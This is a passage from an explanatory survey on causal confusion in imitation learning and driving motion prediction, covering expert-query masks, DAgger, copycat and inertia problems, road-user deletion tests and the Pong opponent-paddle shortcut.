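The policy with more information did better on held-back data but worse on the road. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a policy memorises its training data and does worse on held-back data. In the delivery robot example, a developer couldn't use held-back data to tell the right rule from the wrong ones. With these driving policies, a developer who relied on held-back data would choose the one that crashes more.

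The driving figures don't prove that the policy copied its previous actions, since Wang and colleagues did not test for that. More information can also improve control. Wen and colleagues trained policies for six simulated robots without giving them the robots' velocities. A policy that saw two successive observations beat one that saw a single observation in five of the six tasks, because two observations contain information about how fast the joints are moving. The two-observation policy still did much worse than the expert.

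### Finding the causes with a few questions

In MountainCar, measuring information in the recordings alone did not identify the irrelevant feature. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each feature gave about the expert's action. The two features that the expert used gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the irrelevant marker gave 0.654. A standard method is to check whether a feature still gives information once the previous state and action are known. All three then fell below 0.03 bits, so by this test, none of them would count as a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the car's current position and speed.

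De Haan and colleagues therefore ask the expert about new situations. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one policy under random masks. A mask is a list with a 1 for each feature the policy may see and a 0 for each one it may not. The policy receives the mask along with the visible features, and the mask changes throughout training. A single network thus learns to imitate the expert from any subset of features.
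2. Run the policy with different masks and collect the states it visits. In each state, measure how far the action probabilities under each mask differ from the average over all masks. Keep the states with the most disagreement.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those states.
4. Draw masks and measure how well the policy matches the expert's answers under each one. Use linear regression to fit a score for each feature, and draw masks containing high-scoring features more often as the scores improve. The final policy uses the most probable mask.

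Suppose a driving policy can use two features, a pedestrian ahead and the brake light. In the recordings they nearly always occur together, so a policy that brakes for pedestrians and a policy that brakes when the light is on nearly always choose the same action. They disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, and when the road is clear and the light is on. The expert answers "brake" in the first case and "drive" in the second.

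| Visible features | Pedestrian, light off | Clear road, light on | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | brake | drive | 1 |
| brake light | drive | brake | 0 |
| both | drive | drive | 0.5 |
| neither | drive | drive | 0.5 |

The table assumes that the policy with both features brakes only when both are present, and that the one with neither always drives. Let *p* be 1 if the pedestrian feature is visible and 0 otherwise, and define *l* the same way for the light. The regression then gives

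share correct = 0.5 + 0.5 × p − 0.5 × l

so the pedestrian feature scores +0.5 and the light scores −0.5. The method keeps the pedestrian and hides the light. With ten features there are 1,024 possible masks, but the regression only has to fit ten scores and a constant.

The expert gives ordinary feedback on choices and never says that the brake light is irrelevant. The method can use this feedback to infer which features matter because it comes from states where the features favor different choices. Irrelevant literals could keep T-ARTUE from asking for help, but here disagreement between masks can expose an irrelevant feature because some masks hide it.

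The usual alternative is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The developer runs the learner's current policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. If the policy drives towards a pedestrian while the brake light is off, the expert answers "brake". After enough such answers, the light no longer predicts the action well.

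DAgger doesn't identify the feature at fault, so it needs far more expert queries. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues used about 20 queries, while DAgger took hundreds to reach similar rewards. In Hopper, DAgger took tens of thousands. The masks method identified the relevant features in both tasks, although with expert queries it closed only part of the performance gap the marker caused. The expert answering its queries was a program, and a person may find it hard to say what they would do in an odd situation they didn't get into themselves.

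### When one number mixes several features

Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays. In Pong, for example, a wrong move when the ball is far away may have no effect on the score, while one just before the ball arrives loses the point. Measuring agreement counts both mistakes equally.

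A version of the method that scores features by the total reward from each game, without asking an expert, worked better. In Pong and UpNDown, it raised the policy with the marker to the level of one without it, and it also helped in Enduro. But this version needs a reward function, which developers often lack when they turn to imitation.

In the games, hiding one pixel doesn't hide a ball or a marker, so De Haan and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers and reconstruct the picture from them. They wanted each number to describe one thing, an arrangement called a disentangled representation. For Pong, they checked the result by changing only the numbers their method had classified as irrelevant and reconstructing the picture. The marker changed, but the ball and paddles stayed the same.

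To test how much this separation matters, they mixed the three numbers that describe the state in MountainCar. In the simplest version, a policy would receive the sum and the difference of speed and previous action instead of the two values themselves. Hiding either number would then remove some information about speed and leave some about the previous action.

The score is minus the number of steps to the top. After 20 expert queries, the average score was −140 with separate features and −165 with mixed ones, so mixing added about 25 steps. With 30 practice runs and rewards instead of queries, the scores were −137 with separate features and −145 with mixed ones.

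Wen and colleagues later tried the masks method on only four of their six simulated robots, because the other two had too many features for it. It scored 145 on Hopper, compared with 293 for plain cloning and 1,780 for the expert. They attribute the poor results to the method's failure to separate the features. The method therefore saves the expert a lot of work only if someone can first describe the state so that the irrelevant feature is separate from the others.

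### Cars that won't start and robots that repeat themselves

Covering the dashboard is a good remedy if the policy doesn't need the hidden feature. A car's speed also reflects the driver's previous actions, but a driving policy needs it to decide when to brake.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports an "inertia problem" in simulated driving. In the training data, a car that has stopped at a traffic light is very likely to stay still in the next frame. The policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so the car may fail to set off when the light turns green.

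They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the runs that failed because the car had stood still for at least the last eight seconds. The percentage of such runs rose with the amount of training data. More hours of the same kind of driving mostly add frames in which a stopped car stays stopped.

They tried to fix this by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose an action. This encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free space ahead, and to rely less on the speed reading. In a new town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to set off, and Codevilla and colleagues say this is not a final solution.

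Wen and colleagues study a related fault that they call the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from what it observes. Two successive camera frames are enough to show whether a car was accelerating, even if the dashboard is out of view.

To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. For all six robots, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert. For the Hopper robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. One two-legged robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies for another robot never started moving.

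Their remedy trains two networks against each other. The first turns the observations into an internal summary, from which the policy chooses an action. The second predicts the previous action from this summary, and training penalises the summary when the prediction succeeds. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the next action is often the same. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the penalty applies only to information about the previous action that the next action doesn't contain.

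This raised the score on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, about the same as DAgger with 1,000 expert queries. On the two-legged robot it raised the score from 592 to 1,296, but DAgger with 1,000 queries reached 2,170. The human input comes from the designer, who has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature. Wen and colleagues report that they had not yet achieved significant improvements in tasks with camera images.

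### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

De Haan and colleagues blame these failures on causal confusion. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that the cause is covariate shift, in which the distribution of a policy's inputs changes but the right action for each input stays the same. The policy's own actions produce the shift because each action affects the next input.

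Their case starts from the fact that nothing was hidden in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, since the position, speed and marker were all recorded. Statisticians worry about confounding when an unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the action. If the recordings include everything relevant and cover every combination of features, plain cloning will learn the right rule. The driving data would then contain plenty of pedestrians with the brake light off, and the policy would learn not to rely on the light. On this view, the trouble is too little data or a policy too simple to represent the expert's behaviour.

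Feedback turns a small fault into a serious one. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step while it stays in familiar states, and a task takes 1,000 steps. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1. But if the first mistake leads to unfamiliar states where the policy gets every later step wrong, the expected number rises to about 48. In general, for a mistake probability ε and T steps, the expected number of mistakes under plain cloning is at most T²ε, which is 100 in this example. DAgger trains on the states the learner reaches, and its bound grows only with Tε, provided that a single mistake does limited harm.

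Spencer and colleagues also have experimental evidence from the usual benchmark tasks. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against −99.6 for the expert, and 3,258 on Hopper, against 3,554. They also report reasonable results from repeating de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and different types of model.

They propose using a simulator to find which states the learner visits, then giving more weight to the expert's recordings of those states. This requires no new answers from the expert, but it works only if the expert at least occasionally visited every state the learner will reach. They agree that otherwise someone has to ask the expert.

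The strongest argument for the causal account is that it identifies what to change. Covariate shift explains how errors grow, but it doesn't single out the brake light. De Haan and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a learner can match the expert's response to every possible change in the state only if it relies on the same features as the expert. Anyone who knows which features those are can cover the dashboard without collecting more data.

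Real recordings also omit information. Spencer and colleagues accept that if a hidden factor influences both the state and the expert's action, the causal account is right and even unlimited data won't help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats hidden factors of this kind as the general problem and causal confusion as a special case.

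Shao and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to set airline fares. The people who set the profit margins know about seasonal events missing from the data, but they don't know about changes in operating costs, which also move the final prices. A cloned policy would mistake the effects of costs for expert decisions. Shao and colleagues use older history to separate the two. If cost changes from several steps ago are unrelated to today's, the older records can help predict today's state without containing today's cost noise. They fit the policy so that its average error is zero given those older records. This works only if the noise is added to the expert's action and stops having an effect after a known number of steps.

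Spencer and colleagues better explain why cloning goes wrong in experiments where everything is recorded, and their explanation also fits the inertia problem. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that each extra variable a policy observes makes the training data sparser, so the car is more likely to reach a combination of values it has hardly seen. Collecting enough data to cover every combination is poor advice, though, when training on another 90 hours of driving left more cars stranded. The counterfactual test doesn't depend on which explanation is right, since a policy that stops braking when someone covers the brake light is relying on the wrong feature either way.

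### Starting positions and eye movements

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for irrelevant features without asking an expert questions or using rewards. They rely on the initial state of each demonstration, which experimenters can usually control.

The experimenter chooses the starting states at random, and the expert then demonstrates the task. For each observed feature, the method checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to what the expert does soon afterwards. If none is, it hides the feature. A brake light whose starting state doesn't depend on where the car and pedestrians are would fail this check. Choosing the starting states at random matters because some unknown factor might otherwise affect both the light and the traffic, and make the light look relevant.

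Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their method never hides a feature the expert uses, if the expert isn't misled by irrelevant features and a few other assumptions hold. The method may still keep some irrelevant features. They demonstrated it on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving a jointed arm. The method wouldn't solve the inertia problem, because a car's speed is part of its state and affects what the driver does.

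People also show what matters to them by where they look. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Gaze provides feature-level feedback with no extra effort from the expert, although recording it requires an eye tracker.

For each frame, they make a map that is brightest where the person is looking. It also includes fainter spots for where the person looked just before and just after. They then compare it with a map of the areas that most strongly activate the policy's network, and train the policy to reduce

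total loss = imitation loss + λ × gaze loss

where the gaze loss is the average squared difference between the maps, and λ sets how much it counts. The policy uses eye movements only during training.

In 15 Atari games with the previous action marked on the screen, this method improved scores by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning. Combining it with another gaze method raised the gain to 32.7%. In the driving simulator, it improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Tests on two games suggest that it still works reasonably well when only 20% of the data includes eye movements.

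The marker still lowered scores a lot. In the game DemonAttack, plain cloning scored 734 without the marker and 263 with it. Gaze training raised the score with the marker to 437, but scored 1,123 without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant things can distract experts, and a driver may well glance at another vehicle that turns out not to matter. They also say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Eye movements show which part of a picture matters, but they can't stop a policy from inferring its last action from two successive pictures.

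### A robot that cancels its own advice

Robots from 2025 and 2026 have similar faults. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists three in its review of recent work: policies misled by distracting objects in demonstrations, policies that tie their actions to a particular camera angle, and large robot models that respond little to changes in the wording of an instruction.

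They also describe a new case. A large pretrained model controls a robot, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small add-on network learns from these takeovers to correct the model's actions, while the model itself stays fixed. The correction it should learn is

correction = operator's action − model's action

If the add-on receives the action it has to correct as an input, it can learn to subtract that action completely and put its own guess at the operator's action in its place. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction in this form is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The small network then makes no use of the large model's output and has to learn the whole task from only a few takeovers.

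In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the network that received the model's action as input reduced this to 40%, and the gripper often hovered over the target until time ran out. When the network received only the size of the model's movement, success rose to 95%.

With the new method, two hours of human corrections raised a real robot's success rate at plugging connectors into sockets from 10% to 53.3%. A version of DAgger that retrains the whole model on the same corrections reached 20%. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, but the gap is large.

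Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data would remove this shortcut, which is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' account. With enough data, a capable add-on could still clone the operator accurately, and the robot would work well. The shortcut does harm because the network is small and the takeovers are few, which is the kind of explanation Spencer and colleagues favour.

Guo and colleagues also claim that each known case has needed its own fix or expensive expert queries, and that no fix has been shown to transfer to another case. The evidence mostly supports this. The masks method did worse than plain cloning on some of Wen and colleagues' robots, and Wen and colleagues' own remedy works only if the designer already knows what to remove. But the claim is too strong for DAgger, which helped with both de Haan and colleagues' markers and the copycat problem when it had enough expert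 answers. Gaze training is also a partial exception, since it improved performance in both Atari games with a marker and simulated driving. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not isolate a misleading feature in the driving tests, so the improvement there may have had other causes.

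## Irrelevant road users in motion prediction

De Haan and colleagues knew which feature was irrelevant because they had added it themselves. In recordings of real traffic, somebody has to judge which cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each scene matter to the driver. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) collected such judgements for a large set of driving recordings, then deleted the irrelevant road users and checked whether models still made the same predictions.

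Motion prediction models forecast where a road user will go in the next few seconds, given a map and the recent movements of everyone nearby. They do not choose goals, but the results bear on goal selection because a changed forecast can mean a different manoeuvre. In one scene, a car was about to turn right, and a model's forecasts included the right turn. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the irrelevant road users, the forecasts no longer included the turn.

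### Measuring the error of a forecast

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Roelofs and colleagues tested forecasts of the recording car's own path, up to eight seconds ahead. They scored six proposed paths per scene because a driver approaching a junction may have several sensible options.

Their error measure, minADE (minimum average displacement error), averages the distance between the predicted and actual positions over time for each of the six proposed paths, then takes the lowest average. If the car turns right and the closest proposal is a right turn that is 0.4 metres off on average, the minADE is 0.4 metres, even if the other five proposals go straight on. If the right turn disappears from the proposals and the closest remaining path is 6 metres off on average, the minADE rises to 6 metres.

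### What the labellers decided

The labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every road user whose presence "would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". A road user was irrelevant if a human driver would drive the same way without it. This is the counterfactual test, except that a person imagines the altered scene.

Five people labelled each scene, and Roelofs and colleagues treated a road user as relevant if any of the five had chosen it. They also told labellers to include anyone they were unsure about. They favoured inclusion because missing a relevant road user distorts the test more than including an irrelevant one. If the labellers miss a relevant cyclist, the test deletes the cyclist, and a model that reasonably predicts a faster path in response looks faulty. An irrelevant parked car that is labelled relevant stays in the scene, which only makes the test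 slightly milder.

On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant. These were an average of 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to be relevant, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians.

All five labellers agreed on most of the relevant road users, but 24% were marked relevant by only one. Roelofs and colleagues call relevance an inherently subjective label, and careful people could differ over, for example, a pedestrian waiting near a crossing. Ignoring these single votes would have moved only about 3% of all road users (24% of 13%) into the irrelevant group. But those road users are probably more likely to affect the driver than the rest of the group, so deleting them could have made good models look worse.

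The labellers did not have to trace indirect influences. If the car was at the back of a queue, they only had to mark the vehicle directly in front, even though braking at the head of the queue would eventually affect the car too. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticise this omission in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. They give the example of an elderly pedestrian who makes a second pedestrian change course, which forces a third to slow down. Someone labelling only direct influences on the third pedestrian would call the elderly one irrelevant, so a model that responded correctly when the elderly pedestrian was deleted would appear to make a mistake.

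### Four kinds of deletion

The models receive each scene as a list of road users with their positions and movements, so deleting one is as easy as removing a literal from T-ARTUE's state. Roelofs and colleagues made four altered versions of the scenes:

- The full deletion removes every irrelevant road user.
- The matched deletion removes irrelevant road users at random, as many as there are relevant ones in the scene.
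- The stationary deletion removes everything that stays still, such as parked cars, whether or not it is relevant.
- The relevant deletion removes every relevant road user, to check that the models respond to them at all.

The average error barely changed. For a model called MultiPath++, the full deletion raised it from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or about 5%. But the error fell in 43% of the scenes, which offset increases in others. If it rises by 0.3 metres in one scene and falls by 0.3 metres in another, the average change is zero, although both forecasts changed. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction. The table gives the result as a percentage of the original error.

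| Model | Original error | Full deletion | Matched deletion | Stationary deletion | Relevant deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 37.5% | 16.4% | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 26.8% | 9.3% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 25.7% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 31.1% |

They also tested three versions trained to predict the paths of all road users. Across all six models, the full deletion changed the error by 25% to 38%.

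The change was no more than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but it exceeded 1 metre in a long tail of scenes and reached 8 metres in some. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted that the car might turn right in the middle of a straight road. In another scene, a version of the model that had trained for too long predicted that the car would slow down, although the deletion had left fewer road users on the road.

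Deleting the relevant road users lowered MultiPath++'s error in 42.7% of scenes, although it should have removed information that the model needed. Many of these changes were probably tiny, and a tiny random change is about as likely to move the best predicted path towards the actual one as away from it. A human driver might also have taken a different path if a relevant cyclist hadn't been there, so the recorded path may no longer be the right answer. In that case, a change in error doesn't show whether the model responded well or badly.

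Some improvements do suggest that a road user had caused the model's error. In one scene, SceneTransformer failed to predict that the car would drive forward, possibly because of an irrelevant road user in front of the car. After the full deletion, SceneTransformer predicted the right path.

### Is an emptied street just unusual?

The full deletion removes 87% of the road users in a typical scene. A street with no parked cars may be rare in the training data, so a model could fail there because the scene is unfamiliar, even if it never linked parked cars to a particular path. Roelofs and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. They also suggest that models overfit to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though they are given a map.

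The matched deletion helps separate these explanations. In a scene with 40 road users, 5 of them relevant, the full deletion leaves 5 and the matched deletion leaves 35, so the scene still looks like an ordinary street. Across the six models, the matched deletion changed the error by 8% to 16%, while deleting the same number of relevant road users changed it by 26% to 42%. The models therefore give weight to irrelevant road users even in fairly normal scenes, but they respond two to four times as strongly to relevant ones.

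The gap between the matched and full deletions could come from the number of road users removed, without any effect of novelty. The full deletion removes about 6.7 times as many. If each one shifted the forecast in a random direction, the total effect would grow with the square root of their number, making it about 2.6 times as large. The average changes were 0.051 metres for the matched deletion and 0.131 metres for the full one, which is also a factor of 2.6. This is only a rough calculation, because parked cars in a row are unlikely to have independent effects.

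Rahimi and colleagues also object that road users who are individually irrelevant may matter together. In their simulated crowds, a pedestrian often changed course when more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours disappeared. A model would be right to change its forecast in such cases, and the same problem could affect the matched deletion. It is probably less serious for cars in a distant car park than for people in a dense crowd.

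Deleting one road user at a time can mislead in the opposite way. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two others block its way. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still blocks the car, so both look irrelevant. The labellers' instructions, applied literally, have the same problem, as does any counterfactual test that changes only one feature.

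Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator to rerun scenes without a given pedestrian, measured the true effect, and compared it with the effect that six models predicted. The predicted and true effects differed on average by 0.02 to 0.05 for irrelevant neighbours and by 0.33 to 0.72 for directly relevant ones. They conclude that models already handle the removal of a single irrelevant neighbour fairly well, and that the greater weakness is underestimating relevant neighbours, especially those with indirect effects. This is evidence against reading the 25% to 38% as pure error. But a model that ignored all neighbours would also score almost perfectly on the irrelevant ones, so the small discrepancy doesn't show that the models can distinguish relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones.

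### More data and deliberate deletions

When Roelofs and colleagues trained a version of MultiPath++ on 10% of the data, the full deletion changed the error by an average of 0.448 metres, or 37% of the original error. When they used all the data, the change was 0.226 metres, or 25%. In Codevilla and colleagues' tests, by contrast, more cars got stranded when the model was trained on more driving data. One likely reason is that a driver's own actions leave traces, such as the brake light, in every recording, while a coincidence involving parked cars in a few scenes should have less effect as the number of scenes grows.

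They also deleted road users during training and kept the recorded path as the right answer. The delivery robot's recordings lacked this kind of example, in which the van is absent but the right choice is the same. Deletion can therefore turn a label that marks a feature as irrelevant into ordinary training data.

The simplest version needs no human labels. When each stationary road user had a 10% chance of deletion, the average change under the full deletion fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. The error on unaltered scenes also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. Deleting moving road users as well reduced the change only to 0.209 metres and raised the error on unaltered scenes to 0.948 metres, perhaps because it removed relevant road users more often.

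For the version with human labels, they added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data and randomly deleted only irrelevant road users. The average change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 metres and the ordinary error from 0.395 to 0.373 metres. As a share of the ordinary error, the change fell only from 38% to 37%. The labels seem to have helped less than the crude rule about stationary objects, but the comparison isn't fair because the two experiments used different versions of the model and the original training scenes had no labels.

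Neither experiment trained models on scenes with most road users deleted. A 10% chance of deletion removes about 4 of 40 road users, while the full deletion in the earlier example removes 35. Training on much emptier scenes would show how much of the remaining change is due to novelty, although Roelofs and colleagues found that a 10% chance worked better than 50% or 80% when they deleted road users without using labels.

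Rahimi and colleagues tried more detailed feedback. Using effect sizes from the simulator, they trained a model's internal summary of the scene to change more when they deleted a neighbour with a larger effect. On recordings of basketball players, this lowered the prediction error from 0.562 to 0.544 metres, while training with deletions of irrelevant neighbours gave 0.569 metres. A simulator can easily supply effect sizes, but a person would find it hard to say how many centimetres a cyclist shifts a car's path.

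### Newer models and the same labels

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used the human labels to test two newer models, MTR and EDA. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting the relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. In 2022, the two deletions had almost the same effect, so the newer models seem to separate relevant from irrelevant road users better. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2026 paper used different models and only a fifth of the training data.

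Responding strongly to a relevant road user does not always make a forecast more accurate. Jost and colleagues added road users to each scene in random orders and averaged how much the error changed when a given one was added, which is that road user's Shapley value. Relevant road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecasts, and many made them worse, which fits the odd result from 2022. For irrelevant ones, the pattern was close to chance.

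For QEANet, a model they trained on another dataset, the error was 1.116 metres with no other road users in the scene and 1.053 metres with all of them. Keeping only the helpful ones reduced it to 0.961 metres. No real system could make this selection, because it requires knowing the car's actual path. Including the unhelpful road users also did much less harm in MTR, where the error was 0.700 metres with everyone present and 0.695 metres with only the helpful ones.

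Five QEANet models trained from different random starting points disagreed about which road users were helpful almost as much as random guesses would. If a steady correlation in the data were responsible for the models' weights on road users, the models should largely agree, so the disagreement suggests that many of these weights are accidents of training. In that respect they resemble T-ARTUE's weight on the helicopter's position more than the delivery robot's weight on the red van.

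Jost and colleagues then added a penalty for passing on information about other road users that doesn't help predict the car's path once its own past movement is known. This lowered the effect of deleting irrelevant road users from 12.7% to 11.6% in MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% in EDA. It also lowered the effect of deleting relevant ones, to 58.1% and 65.6%, so the models mostly became slightly less responsive to all road users. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) earlier reported a smaller loss of accuracy under the full deletion for a model that learns which neighbours' information to use. Neither method needs human labels for training.

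*ControlledShifts* (2026) uses the labels to build a harder test. It holds back the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, removes those road users from them, and tests models on the edited scenes. This makes the test scenes as different as possible from the training scenes, so it is a good test of how models cope with unusual streets but a poor way to isolate false links. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes judging the simulated traffic used to train driving policies by the road users that affect the car.

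### Driving models that learn from stated causes

Deletion also works on planners, which choose a car's path. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner for simulated driving that takes a list of objects as input, so researchers can add, move or remove them. They found that it had learned shortcuts from the rigid behaviour of the expert it imitated. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object from this planner's input in turn and uses the change in driving to check whether the planner's attention weights are a good guide to relevance. This method measures the planner's response to each object, but cannot establish whether that response is appropriate.

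One way to supply that information is to train on the causes of each decision. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that writes a short reason and then plans a path. Its training data include 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a decision and its causes. AI models produced most of the labels, and people verified roughly 10%. The human labellers first see only the two seconds before a decision and mark what might influence it. They then watch the next six seconds, name the decision and explain it using only what they marked, the route and traffic rules. This stops them from citing something the driver couldn't yet have seen. A second person checks each of their labels, and auditors then review 10% to 20%.

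On difficult scenes, the model's error was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for one trained without the reasons. In simulation, the car left the road in 11% of runs, down from 17%. These figures show better driving, but they don't measure how much the model depends on irrelevant road users. They also give little evidence of the value of human checking, because the gains came from automatic labels and the developers planned to add more training on human labels.

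Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this model and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They edited the camera images to remove an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match them. Even in unedited scenes, when Alpamayo-1.5's output described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases. A correct reason is therefore weak evidence that the path depends on the right things. The edits removed only objects that the model had named, so they don't show whether removing an unmentioned parked car would also have changed the path.

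*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tests models directly with questions about irrelevant objects, called distractors. An AI model drafted a map of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of these maps, most often because the AI had listed a distractor as a cause. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 32.7% of the questions about distractors correctly, compared with 72.0% for the general model it was built on. On questions about objects that did affect the car, they scored 46.4% and 68.7%, respectively.

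Alpamayo-1.5 did worse on both kinds of question, and the drop was larger for distractors. Part of the drop may come from a weaker ability to answer questions, because Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. Across the 13 models they tested, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned path. The scores are not evidence that training on stated causes makes a path less dependent on irrelevant road users, but they don't disprove it either.

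A direct test would involve training two copies of a driving model, one with the labelled causes and one without, and deleting irrelevant road users from the camera images. Manalu and colleagues' editing method could produce the images. The labels could come from a dataset such as *CASCADE* (2026), in which human experts annotated and reviewed every cause, although nobody has verified their judgements by intervention. The test would also need matched deletions of relevant road users, to detect a model that had just become less responsive to all road users.

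## The opponent's paddle in Pong

The motion prediction models took a list of road users as input. Many agents get only the pixels on a screen, so an irrelevant feature is harder to find and remove.

In Atari's Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to reach 21 points wins. Agents usually learn the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents can win at Pong while lining up their own paddle with the opponent's paddle instead of with the ball.

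### A paddle that follows the ball

The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

A rough calculation shows that the opponent's paddle indicates the ball's height accurately enough for an agent to play by. If the ball's height were spread evenly over a court about 156 pixels high, a correlation of 99.6% would let an agent guess that height from the opponent's paddle with a typical error of about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent would usually still hit the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable sign of the ball's position than the ball itself.

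Because the correlation comes from a rule of the game, an agent can play millions of rallies without meeting an exception.

Delfosse and colleagues therefore changed the game. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. This is close to an ideal counterfactual test because only the visibility of the paddle changes. Agents that had easily beaten the visible opponent now scored no better than random play, whether they learned from pixels or from a list of objects.

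### From objects to a decision tree

The researchers came across the fault while reading the rules of an agent they had designed to be readable. They call the design a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all the information has to pass through a set of quantities that people can understand. A SCoBot has two of these before it chooses an action:

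1. It turns each frame into a list of objects with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, size and colour. In Pong, the main objects are the ball and the two paddles.
2. It calculates relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. It chooses an action from the relations and any properties passed on with them. A small neural network learns to do this from rewards, and a separate program then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

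Anyone can follow the path through the tree for a given frame. In Skiing, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away in a particular direction, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the path depends on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This led Delfosse and colleagues to look more closely at how the opponent moves, then measure the correlation and hide the opponent's paddle.

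SCoBots performed about as well as agents that learned from pixels across nine Atari games, so making them readable did little harm to their performance. But they were spared the hardest part, because they got an almost error-free list of objects from the game's memory, while a robot would have to recognise objects in a camera image. In a test with less reliable lists, each object had a 5% chance of being missing and positions were typically a few pixels off. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

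The relations matter more for the tree than for the network. Without them, the tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games. A tree that tests one number at a time can't easily compute the distance between two paddles from their positions, as a network can.

### Why the attribution maps looked sensible

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Delfosse and colleagues made these maps for agents that learned Pong from pixels, and found that they highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player would watch all three, using the ball to decide where to be and the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim, so anyone who checked the maps would probably have approved the agents.

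The maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but they show only where the important pixels are, not how the agent uses them. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to aim and one that uses it to find the ball could produce the same map. The decision tree distinguishes between them because it explicitly compares the heights of the two paddles.

This is a stronger objection to attribution maps than noisy results would be, because a developer can see that a noisy map is useless. These maps gave a plausible but mistaken reason to trust the agent.

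### Removing the opponent

To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, a step they call pruning, and retrained the agent. Unlike an irrelevant literal in T-ARTUE, which can keep a small weight, a pruned object has none.

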